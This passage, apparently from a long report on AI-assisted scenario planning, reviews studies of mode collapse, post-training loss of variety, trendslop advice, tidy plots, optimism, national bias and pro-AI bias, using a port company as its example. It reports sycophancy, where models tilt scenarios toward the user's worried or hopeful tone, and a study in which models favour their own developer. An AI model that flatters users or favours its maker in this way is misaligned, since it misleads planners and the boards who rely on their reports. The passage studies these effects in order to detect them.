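Models shifted the tone as well. Fundal and Bizzoni (2026), in *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, analysed 87 of the human-model stories and scored each turn from negative to positive. Models followed their partner's tone more closely than people did, but their turns were slightly more positive on average (0.004 against −0.089, where a typical turn lay about 0.4 from the average). The gap is wider when people and models write separately, with turns in the later study averaging −0.187 in stories by two people and +0.116 in stories by two models.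 Not all models were more positive than people, since Claude's turns averaged −0.219.

For scenario work, this suggests that a planner who drafts with a model will have to supply most of the surprises. The model will probably make them fit the story, and it will probably do the same with a stray worry in the first message, even if nobody asked it to. Its tendency towards the positive works against that worry, and may help explain why the Time Machine softened a catastrophe that one group had asked for.

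The evidence is limited because the studies used short pieces of fiction, mostly by people recruited at a Danish university, and models that are now old. An instruction to continue a partner's story invites elaboration, although people given the same instruction elaborated less than the models did. Neither study counted how many different futures a pair of writers would produce over several stories, which is what matters for a scenario set.

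### Requesting the set under opposed wordings

Planners can test their own requests without knowing what the right scenarios are. *SWAY* (2026) uses the same principle to measure sycophancy in general: change the wording, keep the content, and see whether the answer moves. For a scenario set, the steps could be:

1. State the decision, the time horizon and the relevant facts, but not the outcome anyone prefers.
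2. Hide the author's view. Cut phrases such as "I believe" and "we expect", turn claims into questions, and start a new conversation with the product's memory switched off. A colleague or a second model can do the rewriting. Dubois and colleagues found that having one model turn claims into questions before another answered reduced sycophancy more than telling a model not to be sycophantic.
3. Make two copies of this neutral request and add one sentence to each, worried in one and hopeful in the other. Neither sentence may contain a new fact or an instruction.
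4. Generate equally many scenarios from all three versions, using the same model and settings and a new conversation for each scenario.
5. Shuffle the results and give them to someone who doesn't know which wording produced which. That person sorts the endings by a rule that the team wrote down beforehand.

Suppose the port company generates 20 scenarios per wording and counts an ending as bad if the terminal fails to cover its costs by 2040. Under the worried wording, 14 of the 20 scenarios (70%) end badly, compared with 5 (25%) under the hopeful wording, a difference of 45 percentage points. If the wording had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in a hundred comparisons. The size of the effect is still uncertain because there are only 20 scenarios per wording, and a rough 95% interval runs from 17 to 73 points.

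Smaller tests provide very little evidence. A planner who requests one set of four scenarios under each wording might get three bad endings from one and one from the other, but chance alone would produce a gap that large, 50 percentage points, almost half the time. Generating each scenario in a new conversation matters for the same reason. If the model writes four scenarios in one reply, each depends on those before it, so 20 scenarios produced this way carry less information than 20 written separately.

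The neutral request helps to locate the shift. If 13 of its 20 scenarios end badly, the hopeful sentence caused most of the shift. Scenarios are not forecasts, so no share of bad endings is correct, including the neutral request's 13 out of 20. Rather than average the two sets, the planners should read the futures that appeared under only one wording, ask what would have to happen for each to come about, and keep those that still seem plausible. A shift near zero suggests that tone had little effect on the endings, but both wordings may still leave out the same futures.

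The priming studies suggest that people might shift just as much, so a fair comparison would also require giving the worried and hopeful briefs to two human workshops.

### The case for following the user

The strategy director might object that framing the question is her job. She knows the company, and her bad feeling may come from twenty years of watching customers leave. A model that ignored it would discard information, and one that disputed every premise couldn't help her explore any of them. Researchers accept part of this objection. Seo and colleagues note that deferring to the user may make sense when a question is open to dispute, as nearly every question about 2040 is. The UK AI Security Institute, in its public summary of *Ask Don't Tell*, accepts that some conversations call for validation or emotional support.

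The objection holds for instructions and evidence, but it is weak on tone. Tone doesn't show the model whether the feeling comes from twenty years of experience or one bad meeting. If customers have been leaving, the director can write that down so that her colleagues can check it, which they can't do with a mood. The board members who read the scenarios will probably never see the request, so 14 bad endings out of 20 will look to them like a conclusion about trade. The director may also take those endings as independent support for her view, much like the innovation managers who used ChatGPT to confirm their beliefs.

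A team that wants dark scenarios can still ask for them deliberately and label them as such. Neutral wording also has a weakness, because removing the user's view gives the model's tendencies more influence over which futures appear.

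## Why repeated requests return similar futures

Suppose the port company's strategy director removes her own views from the request and sends it twenty times, each in a new conversation. The twenty responses will probably repeat a handful of storylines in different words. This concentration on a few likely answers is called mode collapse, after the mode, the most common value in a distribution.

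Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". They print three stories from plain requests, and in all three a woman named Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. One story adds a note on the fridge, another a half-read book. Each reads well enough alone, and the similarity shows only when someone compares them.

Mode collapse is easier to measure when the answer is a single word or number. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. When they ruled out 42, about half the answers were 37. They also told the model to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B.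 Yet when they asked for the whole distribution in one reply, the model gave 70% and 30%.

The model could therefore describe the less likely answer, but repeated requests never produced it. A higher temperature would not have helped much. On some of these tasks, the top answer's score was at least 14 points above the runner-up's. By the temperature formula, a gap of 14 requires a temperature of about 17 to give a 70/30 split, but the interface allows at most 2. GPT-4o is an old model, but *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites later work that found the same mismatch in frontier models.

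A scenario contains hundreds of small choices, so no two will match word for word. But a few early choices, such as whether trade grows or shrinks, determine most of the story. If the model makes those the same way each time, random variation in the later wording won't produce a different future.

### How ratings can sharpen a distribution

If preference training did nothing but maximise the reward model's average score, the assistant would do best by always giving the top-scoring answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to this objective. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, which the derivation below takes to be the base model. For a given request, training then maximises

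$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $y$ is a possible answer, $r(y)$ is its reward, $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the base model, and $\pi(y)$ is its probability after training. The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving them.

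At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The quantity $r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ must therefore be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves that if one answer's reward exceeds another's by $\beta$, training multiplies its odds against the other by $e$, or about 2.7. Two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the base model. So if raters liked a story about a trade boom and a story about an embargo equally, this training would not change the odds of one against the other.

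Zhang and colleagues argue that raters are not so neutral. People tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency the researchers call typicality bias. A base model gives familiar text a high probability, so they use the logarithm of that probability as a measure of familiarity and split the reward into two parts:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_0(y)$$

The first part is the answer's real usefulness, and $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to familiarity. (The original equation also has a noise term, which cancels out.) Putting this reward into the previous formula turns the familiarity part into an extra power of the base probability:

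$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The second factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so it cancels when they are compared. Their relative probabilities then depend only on the base probability raised to a power, which is above 1 whenever raters favour familiar text at all. The effect resembles a lower temperature, except that it acts on whole answers and training builds it into the model.

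### Four futures before and after

Suppose a base model writes four equally useful futures for the port with the probabilities in the table. Suppose also that the power is 3, which means $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives the last column.

| Future | Base model | Cubed | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade grows steadily | 40% | 0.064 | 64% |
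| Trade splits into rival blocs | 30% | 0.027 | 27% |
| Factories move closer to their customers | 20% | 0.008 | 8% |
| A war closes the main shipping route | 10% | 0.001 | 1% |

After training, the chance that none of ten separate requests returns the war scenario rises from about 35% (0.9¹⁰) to about 90% (0.99¹⁰), even though the order of the scenarios hasn't changed and no rater disliked the war. To have a 95% chance of seeing the war at least once, the director would need 29 requests with the base model and 299 after training. The chance that all four scenarios in a set describe steady growth rises from under 3% to about 17%.

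The example is simplified, because the formula applies to whole texts and a model can write each future in many ways. The arithmetic holds if all four futures spread their probability over possible texts in a similar way. A future that the base model would write in many ways, each unlikely, would lose even more probability than the table suggests.

### Do raters really prefer familiar text?

Zhang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, and found that the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. An increase of one standard deviation in the probability measure raised the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 42% or 47%, depending on the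 base model, and the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65. In four other collections of preferences, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. In one of these, the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people.

The bias looks real, but its size in practice is unknown. The estimate of 0.57 can't be used in the formula for $\gamma$, because the researchers calculated it from the average probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Developers of commercial models also rarely publish $\beta$. The power of 3 in the example is an illustration, and the real figure could be much closer to 1.

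The HelpSteer raters may also have been rewarding clarity rather than familiarity. The answers were matched on correctness but could still differ in clarity, and a clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful and more probable under a base model. Training would still favour probable answers in much the same way, but it would be harder to call the raters biased, and asking them to ignore familiarity wouldn't remove the effect.

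### Which stage of training removes the variety

If raters' preferences were the main cause, most of the variety should disappear during preference training. Researchers can check this by comparing copies of open models saved after each training stage, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy. Before preference training, developers fine-tune the model to imitate good example answers. Preference training often uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

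Zhang and colleagues followed the open model Tulu 3 through these stages on a poetry task. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did the same for two versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, from summaries and mathematics to stories. Both teams measured variety as the average difference in meaning between answers to the same request. The table gives the losses as a share of the base model's variety.

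| Model and tasks | Lost in fine-tuning on examples | Lost in preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, poems | 54% | 22% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 62% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 38% | 23% |

In all three cases, most of the loss of diversity occurred before the model was trained on any preferences. This weakens the case for typicality bias as the main explanation, and part of the evidence comes from the paper that proposed that explanation.

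Other studies attribute more of the loss of variety to preference training. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had small open models write 50 stories for each of 53 prompts, and found that DPO had the largest effect on variety in the two model families whose training stages they could compare. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which fine-tuning on examples preserved variety and DPO reduced it. In Jang and colleagues' tests on OLMo 2, the two stages reduced the model's ability to follow a stated distribution by about the same amount.

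The source of the example answers may explain much of the disagreement. Olmo 3 Think lost most of its variety when it was trained on about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. Olmo 3 Instruct started from this narrowed model and regained some variety while training on a wider range of sources, then lost it again in preference training. The two versions ended up with similar levels of variety, 38% and 34% of the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affects when and how sharply variety falls, but not how low it ends up.

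*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on biased raters. Example answers cover far fewer subjects and plots than the text of the web, and a model that imitates them well will copy this narrowness. In the paper's experiments, models that fitted the examples more closely wrote less varied stories, and adding more examples reduced variety further. Typicality bias could still play a part at this stage if it reaches the example answers through the models that wrote them, as may happen with sycophancy. On present evidence, typicality bias is probably one of several causes, and preference ratings can't account for the whole loss of variety.

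Planners can misjudge how varied a set of scenarios is if they judge by eye. When Karouzos and colleagues asked for 16 stories from one prompt, the base model's stories had as much variety as 6.9 completely different ones. After post-training, the figure was about 2.6. Meanwhile, the wording became more varied in Olmo 3 Think, where an index of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Four scenarios from a model like this could share almost no phrases and still describe the same future.

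### Findings that point the other way

The narrower stories were also better, beating the base model's more than 97% of the time when judged by another model. A version of Olmo 3 that skipped both fine-tuning on examples and preference training kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, but its stories were no better than the base model's. So some of the variety that post-training removes is unwanted, such as text that goes off topic or stops making sense.

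Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, built this into their measure. For creative writing, they scored each pair of answers by

$$d = q_1 \times q_2 \times (1-s)$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the quality of the two answers and $s$ is their similarity, all between 0 and 1. On this measure, models that had been through preference training were more varied than base models and than models trained only on examples, and larger models were more varied than smaller ones. Without the quality terms, preference training reduced variety here too.

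A made-up example shows how both results can hold. If a base model's answers have a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.4, a pair scores 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.15. If post-training raises quality to 0.9 and similarity to 0.7, a pair scores 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.7), or about 0.24. The score rises by about 60% even though the answers differ half as much.

The right measure for a planner depends on how many drafts she can discard. If she will generate four scenarios and use all four, quality matters a great deal, and a base model would serve her badly. If she can generate two hundred and discard the unusable ones, the variety among the rest is what matters. Shypula and colleagues measured variety among usable outputs directly only for computer programs, and found that preference training reduced variety among programs that ran without errors.

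Findings on model size also conflict. Springer and colleagues compared models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and found that larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger post-trained models wrote less varied ones. They did not weight variety by quality, which probably explains most of the difference from Shypula's result. Either way, a more capable model seems likely to have learned a wider range of possible futures, but its answers won't necessarily include more of them.

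*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) is the most striking exception. It found more variety within each genre in AI-generated fiction than in human fiction. But its prompts drew at random on 233 invented author biographies, so the model was not answering the same request repeatedly. The AI texts also did not cover quite the same range as the human ones, so a varied set can still miss what people would have written.

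### Models compared with human storytellers

The stage-by-stage results don't show how people would do on the same task. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) made that comparison in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, using 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction. For each prompt, they took two well-rated human stories of 200 to 300 words. They chose stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that one author was unlikely to have copied the other. Ten models each wrote two stories per prompt. They included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were among the strongest models of early 2026.

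A judge read one reference story and two candidates, all from the same prompt, and chose the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference. This avoided asking anyone to rate creativity. People in India and Nigeria judged each of 100 such triplets twice, and the two judgements agreed 86% of the time.

When the reference story came from a model and the candidates were a story by a person and a story by a different model, people chose the model's story as more similar to the reference 91% of the time. When the model's candidate came from the same model as the reference, they chose it every time, although there were only seven such triplets. When the reference and the other candidate were both by people, they still chose the model's story in 8 of 11 triplets, so a person's story usually resembled a model's story more than another person's. Eleven triplets are too few to settle this,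 since 11 coin tosses would give eight or more heads about one time in nine.

Thennal D K and Hatzel automated the judging to cover all ten models. GPT-5 broke each story down into themes, actions and outcomes, and software compared the results. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. It gave each writer a self-similarity score, which is how often a second story by the same writer was more similar to the first than a story by someone else was. If all stories were equally alike, the score would be 50%.

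- Most of the larger models scored between 80% and 90%, and Kimi K2.5 scored 73.9%.
- An early copy of a small Olmo 3 model, trained only on example answers, had the lowest score of any model at 62.6%.
- People, treated as a single group, scored 30.8%.

The human score is surprisingly low, meaning that in about 69% of cases a model's story was closer to a person's story than another person's was. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret this as a sign that frontier models converge on a "mean" narrative, which is close to individual human stories but lacks the variety among human authors.

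This is less paradoxical if we picture each human story as a point scattered around an average with variance $\sigma^2$. On average, the squared distance between two people's stories is $2\sigma^2$, while the squared distance from one person's story to the average story is only $\sigma^2$. A writer who always produced the average story would therefore seem closer to each person than people are to one another, yet would have no variety. This also helps explain why a planner can read a generated scenario, find it much like what a colleague might have written, and wrongly conclude that a set of such scenarios would cover her colleagues' ideas.

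The size of the effect depends on the judge. When GPT-5 compared whole stories and the researchers kept only its most confident verdicts, the human score fell to 6.8% against the frontier models but was 50% against the small Olmo models. Confident verdicts probably overrepresent the clearest cases, and GPT-5 may respond to a style it shares with other models. The researchers attribute the trend to scale and post-training, but their groups of models differ in many other ways, and they had to exclude the base model because it couldn't write coherent stories. The finding that models repeat themselves more than people do is better supported, since the human judges and the automated methods agree on it.

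Different models also wrote similar stories. When the reference story came from a model, a human's story was the closer match only 9% to 17% of the time. A planner who sends the same request to a second assistant may therefore get less variety than she expects, though researchers dispute how alike different companies' models are.

### How far short stories resemble scenarios

The story comparison captures much of what matters in a scenario set. Its definition of similarity comes from *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a shared research exercise in which annotators considered the course of action, the outcomes and the abstract theme, but not the concrete setting. Planners want scenarios to differ in much the same respects. Two futures in which a price war ruins the terminal are versions of the same story, even if one is set in Rotterdam and the other in Singapore. Abdelwahed and colleagues' program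 is stricter and counts scenarios as different only if they end differently on the chosen drivers.

Unlike Reddit stories, scenarios also have to be plausible and relevant to a decision, and a request for one usually includes facts about an organisation. These requirements rule out many of the strange ideas that give amateur fiction its variety, so the gap between people and models may be smaller for scenarios.

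The human baseline also favours the human writers because it consists of strangers who wrote separately, while people in a workshop talk to each other and agree on a set of scenarios. One planner writing four scenarios alone might also repeat herself, but the study did not measure how similar two stories by the same person are. Comparing one model with many people makes most sense when many organisations rely on the same assistant.

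Evidence from non-fiction suggests that the problem extends beyond stories. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared six models with people on writing mathematics problems and giving feedback on essays, and all six were more repetitive on both tasks. About 49% of the human problems asked pupils to compute something, compared with 81% of the models' problems. Problems that asked pupils to analyse something or to connect ideas each made up less than 1% of the models' problems. As in the example of the four futures, the most common kind took a larger share and others almost disappeared. Masking surface details in the essay feedback widened the gap between models and people, so some of the models' apparent variety was superficial.

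Repetition can also mislead a planner about how likely a future is. If 15 of her 20 scenarios end in steady growth, she may take that count as evidence that steady growth is likely. Karouzos and colleagues tested models on questions designed around common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers from each model. This was less accurate than taking a single answer from the same model, because the models kept repeating the misconception.

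## Which futures the training data favours

Suppose the port company solves the repetition problem and gets twenty scenarios with different storylines. A trade war halves traffic in one, a rival port opens in another, and a drought closes a canal in a third. But in all twenty, the managers notice the problem in time and agree on a response, and the port recovers by 2040, so the company has no scenario in which the managers fail.

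The stories differ widely, but within the wrong range of futures, so mode collapse doesn't explain this fault. Training data makes a model more likely to write some futures than others, and post-training can strengthen that tendency. Repeating the request won't help much if the model hardly ever writes the missing future.

### Where the leanings come from

One source of bias is what people have already written about the future. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by three older models with forecasts by people on the forecasting site Metaculus. On technology questions that closed before ChatGPT appeared, people overestimated the chance of the event by 25 percentage points on average, and the models overestimated it by almost the same amount. Across five topics, the errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.87. Spiro infers that the models learned human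 misjudgements from human writing. The evidence is slight, since there were only 16 such technology questions. People and models also answered many of the same questions, so a few surprising outcomes could have made both err in the same direction.

Developers and raters add their own leanings. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with the assistants made from them, using their score for estimates of success and failure. Post-training lowered the score for all five of Alibaba's Qwen models and raised it for all four of Meta's Llama models. Each pair shared its raw training text, so the shifts must have come from post-training.

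Training data also stop at a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that forecasting error jumped for questions after September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and after January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2, when their training data end. People found the earlier and later questions about equally hard. The models did better on the earlier ones because their training data included the outcomes, and telling them to ignore this information didn't remove the advantage. A planner therefore can't judge a model's foresight by asking it for scenarios of a year its training data cover. She also has to supply recent events or let the model search for them. Even the timing of events in a scenario may depend on the model. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), the dates that models predicted for scientific advances clustered, most visibly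 around mid-2025 for Llama 3.3.

### The trendslop experiments

The best-known evidence of a shared leaning comes from business advice. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, use "trendslop" to mean a model's tendency to recommend fashionable ideas where it should reason about the situation. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-5 through its programming interface, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. Each had to choose between two opposed strategies, in seven different pairs:

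- exploring new markets or exploiting existing ones
- centralising or decentralising authority
- short-term or long-term performance
- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental innovation
- differentiation (a distinctive product at a premium price) or commoditisation (a standard product at low cost)
- automation, which replaces workers, or augmentation, which helps them do more.

Each model made each choice 50 times, giving 2,450 answers in all. On most pairs, nearly all the models leaned towards the same option. They favoured differentiation, augmentation and long-term performance most consistently, and differed clearly only on whether to explore or exploit.

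The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on ChatGPT to see whether better prompts would help. They reversed the order of the options, told the model that it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, and promised a reward for success. For differentiation and augmentation, no rewording reduced the share of favoured answers by as much as 2%. On the other five pairs, rewording typically moved the answers by 22%, sometimes towards the favoured option and sometimes away. Most of this effect came from the order of the options, since reversing it cut the favoured answers by 19%.

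Another set of more than 15,000 trials varied the type of company, such as a bank, a hospital, a technology start-up or a traditional construction firm, and how fully it was described, from a bare label to a detailed description. These changes moved the answers by 11% on average, again in both directions. Both sets of trials used only ChatGPT, although *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the 15,000 simulations as covering all seven models.

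Because of the order effect, testing only one ordering can misstate a preference. If ChatGPT chose the long term in 90% of runs with one order and 71% with the other, its preference apart from order would be about 80%. The forced choice also hides what a user would normally see. When ChatGPT could answer freely, it often recommended both strategies at once, which Romasanta and colleagues call the "hybrid trap". A similar habit in scenario writing would blur the differences between futures that planners intended as opposites.

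Company details may matter more than these trials suggest. In *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025), describing an organisation's culture substantially changed the models' answers, including those on long-term and short-term thinking. Models were most likely to agree that social responsibility and profit go together when the company had a family-like culture, and least likely when it had a competitive one. This is compatible with the trials above if a stated culture works almost like an instruction about which answer to give, while "construction firm" doesn't suggest one.

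### From preferred strategies to preferred futures

Romasanta and colleagues asked models for advice on what a company should do, not for scenarios of what might happen to it, so their results are indirect evidence here. A model could recommend differentiation every time and still write a convincing future in which a lower-priced rival wins.

A link is still plausible, because scenarios are full of companies and governments making decisions. If a model usually has them collaborate and plan for the long term, price wars and panicky cuts will become rare in its scenarios. Researchers could test this by counting the strategies that characters adopt in a few hundred generated scenarios, but none of the studies in this section did so.

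A small trial by Cho and Koshiyama shows that a model's leaning in one task may not carry over to another. They gave seven models the same ten situations and changed only the task. When models rated how significant the opportunities and the risks were, the two ratings added up to well over 100. When models rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting, the two ratings added up to less than 100 in six of the seven models. Cho and Koshiyama call the first result optimism and the second caution, but those labels are doubtful for the same reason as in their main test.

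The favoured strategies might also be right on average. Suppose differentiation is better for 70% of companies. An adviser who knows nothing else and always recommends it will be right 70% of the time. One who recommends it to a random 70% of companies, and the alternative to the rest, will be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Giving everyone the same advice can therefore be the best available guess. Romasanta and colleagues cite Walmart and Costco as companies that succeeded through low costs, but two successes don't show how often that strategy is better. They also report no answers from human consultants, who may well follow the same fashions.

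This defence works for advice but not for a scenario set, because a planner also needs to see the other 30%. Four futures that all show the common case leave that 30% out.

### Tidy stories

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) examines how models arrange events in fiction. It used a model to derive a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then wrote stories from the prompts. Including the originals, this gave 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words. One of the five models, Gemini 3 Flash, also answered the same 304 questions about the plot, characters, timing and style of every story. People who checked a sample of 240 answers mostly agreed with it.

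| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| The story ends in understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |

The AI stories also had tighter chains of cause and effect and fewer jumps in time, while human authors left more endings ambiguous. Human stories varied more, and the average human story differed from the average AI story. By the researchers' measure, the human average was 1.6 times as far from the models' averages as the models' averages were from one another. Making the models' stories more varied around the same average would therefore not be enough to reproduce the human ones.

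Editing the prose probably wouldn't help either. The researchers had Gemini rewrite clichés and overblown passages in 278 of its own stories. A classifier that used only narrative choices still distinguished the edited stories from human ones almost as well, with its score falling from 95.5% to 93.9%.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap for scenario work. Editors had accepted the human stories, whose writers never saw the prompts. Russell and colleagues chose their questions to tell the writers apart, so the list favours differences over similarities. A consultant's scenarios may be as tidy as a model's, but the study didn't compare them.

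Tidy plots do more harm in a scenario than in a short story. The protagonist of a scenario is often the organisation itself or its government, and if its own decision resolves the crisis, the plan has had an easy test. A single chain of causes also leaves out coincidences. For example, a storm might damage the port's cranes in the same month that dockworkers strike over pensions. Neither event causes the other, and the port might cope with either alone, but both draw on the same cash reserve. A tidy ending can also leave out difficult decisions. If sanctions drag on for fifteen years, the port has to decide whether to maintain idle berths, but it avoids that decision if a treaty ends the sanctions in the final paragraph.

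Planners want some causal order in a scenario, and Shell's planners did their best work by tracing why each oil-producing country would act as it did. A good scenario is also internally consistent, but this only requires that its events don't contradict one another. An event doesn't have to follow from the one before it, and the final event doesn't have to resolve anything.

### Optimism and the status quo

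The most direct evidence of optimism comes from the healthcare scenarios and Time Machine workshops described earlier, which used older models. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) cites similar evidence from fiction, a study in which model stories were uniformly more positive and less tense than human ones. But some model fiction is darker. Russell and colleagues' automated reader tagged the settings of 88% of Gemini's stories as bleak and oppressive, and Claude's turns in the co-written stories were negative on average. A story with a bleak setting can still end tidily, so a planner should check the stories' endings as well as their tone.

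Telling a model to be less optimistic may not be enough. When Cho and Koshiyama added a warning about optimism to GPT-5.4's instructions, its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, about a third of its score on their main test.

A bias towards the status quo is easier to measure when the real outcome is known. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) gave models details of unemployed Americans from household surveys and asked for each person's status a month later. About half were still unemployed. Three of the strongest models, Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 astra, predicted that 94% to 100% of the group would be, and failed to identify anyone who had left the labour force. Each prediction was reasonable by itself, because staying unemployed was the most common outcome, but together they describe a month in which almost nobody's situation changes. A set of scenarios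 can go wrong in the same way if each one follows the most likely path.

The same models exaggerated how people respond to a change. Asked how much of a permanent 10% rise in income they would spend or donate, the median household answered 5%, while the models predicted 30% to 40%. "Status-quo bias" is therefore too simple a description. Models may keep conditions too stable until a prompt introduces a shock, and then overstate how strongly people react.

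Stability also dominates stories written by one small, older model, gpt-4o-mini. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked it for 50 stories about each of 236 countries. Norwegian stories had fjords and Palestinian ones had olive trees, but most stories in the collection had the same plot, in which someone in a small town or village solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. Real conflicts were softened or missing. A planner who looked only at the settings might think the stories were varied.

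### Countries and languages

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) traces language models' national leanings mainly to post-training rather than to web text. Bladon and Bent gave models invented incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of seven small base models were close to neutral. After post-training, six of the seven model families had shifted towards their developer's country or region. The largest shift was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

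Most of the other shifts were much smaller, and seven coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight. The base models might also have had leanings that a forced choice didn't reveal. For a scenario about a naval clash, the result is at least a reason to check who starts the conflict in each version and whose response looks measured.

The language of the request can also matter. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing only the language changed how far models agreed with pro-Russian or pro-Ukrainian framings of events. Cho and Koshiyama found that language had much less effect on probabilities for everyday situations, where differences between models were 4.7 times as large as those between languages. Language may therefore matter most on topics where countries that speak different languages already disagree.

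Names can have a similar effect. In *Insidious by Design* (2026), a qualitative study of how chatbots complete stories about South Africans, ChatGPT gave a character called Schalk a detailed timeline for his future but gave one called Nompilo no plans and no career. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

There is even less evidence from real scenario work. *AI-Driven Climate Policy Scenario Generation for Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) warns that Western training text could give the scenarios a Western slant, but its evaluators scored the quality of the answers and did not measure slant.

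### AI as the answer to everything

Models also give AI itself a prominent place in their answers. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for five recommendations on what to study, where to invest, which career to choose or what kind of company to start. None of the 100 prompts mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. AI may deserve to rank that highly, and the prompts asked for the best options "right now", which favours whatever is currently popular.

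The researchers therefore also compared the models' salary estimates with standard rates reported in US government filings. Models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for closely matched other jobs. Changing only the job title to an AI one raised the estimate by about 10%. However, because the benchmark was a standard rate and the researchers matched jobs by occupation, state and wage level, it might hardly reflect any real premium for AI skills.

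The comparison of degree programmes is more convincing because it uses actual counts. Models overestimated the number of degrees and other credentials awarded by AI programmes 28% more than those awarded by similar computing programmes. The gap was only about 15% for programmes with a record from the previous year, so part of it may come from guesses about new programmes. All eleven models were biased in the same direction in both comparisons.

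For a scenario set, the risk is that AI drives all four futures and succeeds in each. A port's scenarios might then include none in which its automated cranes perform poorly. Scenarios about the AI industry need another check, because a model may favour its own developer. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that all the Anthropic models it tested favoured Anthropic when giving advice about job offers. OpenAI's models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

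### Checking what the scenarios share

A planner can't correct for every leaning in advance, since they differ between models and may change with each release. She can instead look for what her own scenarios have in common:

1. Reduce each scenario to a few lines: what happens first, who acts, what stays as it is today and how it ends.
2. List every assumption that holds in all of them, including things that none of them mentions.
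3. For each assumption, name someone who would dispute it, and ask that person why if possible.
4. Keep the assumption if events have already settled it, as with Wack's flood on the Ganges. Otherwise, write a future in which the person who disputes it is right.

For the port, the list might look like this:

| Shared assumption | Who would dispute it | Future to add |
|---|---|---|
| Managers notice the problem in time | A former customer who complained for years | The port finds out when the contracts end |
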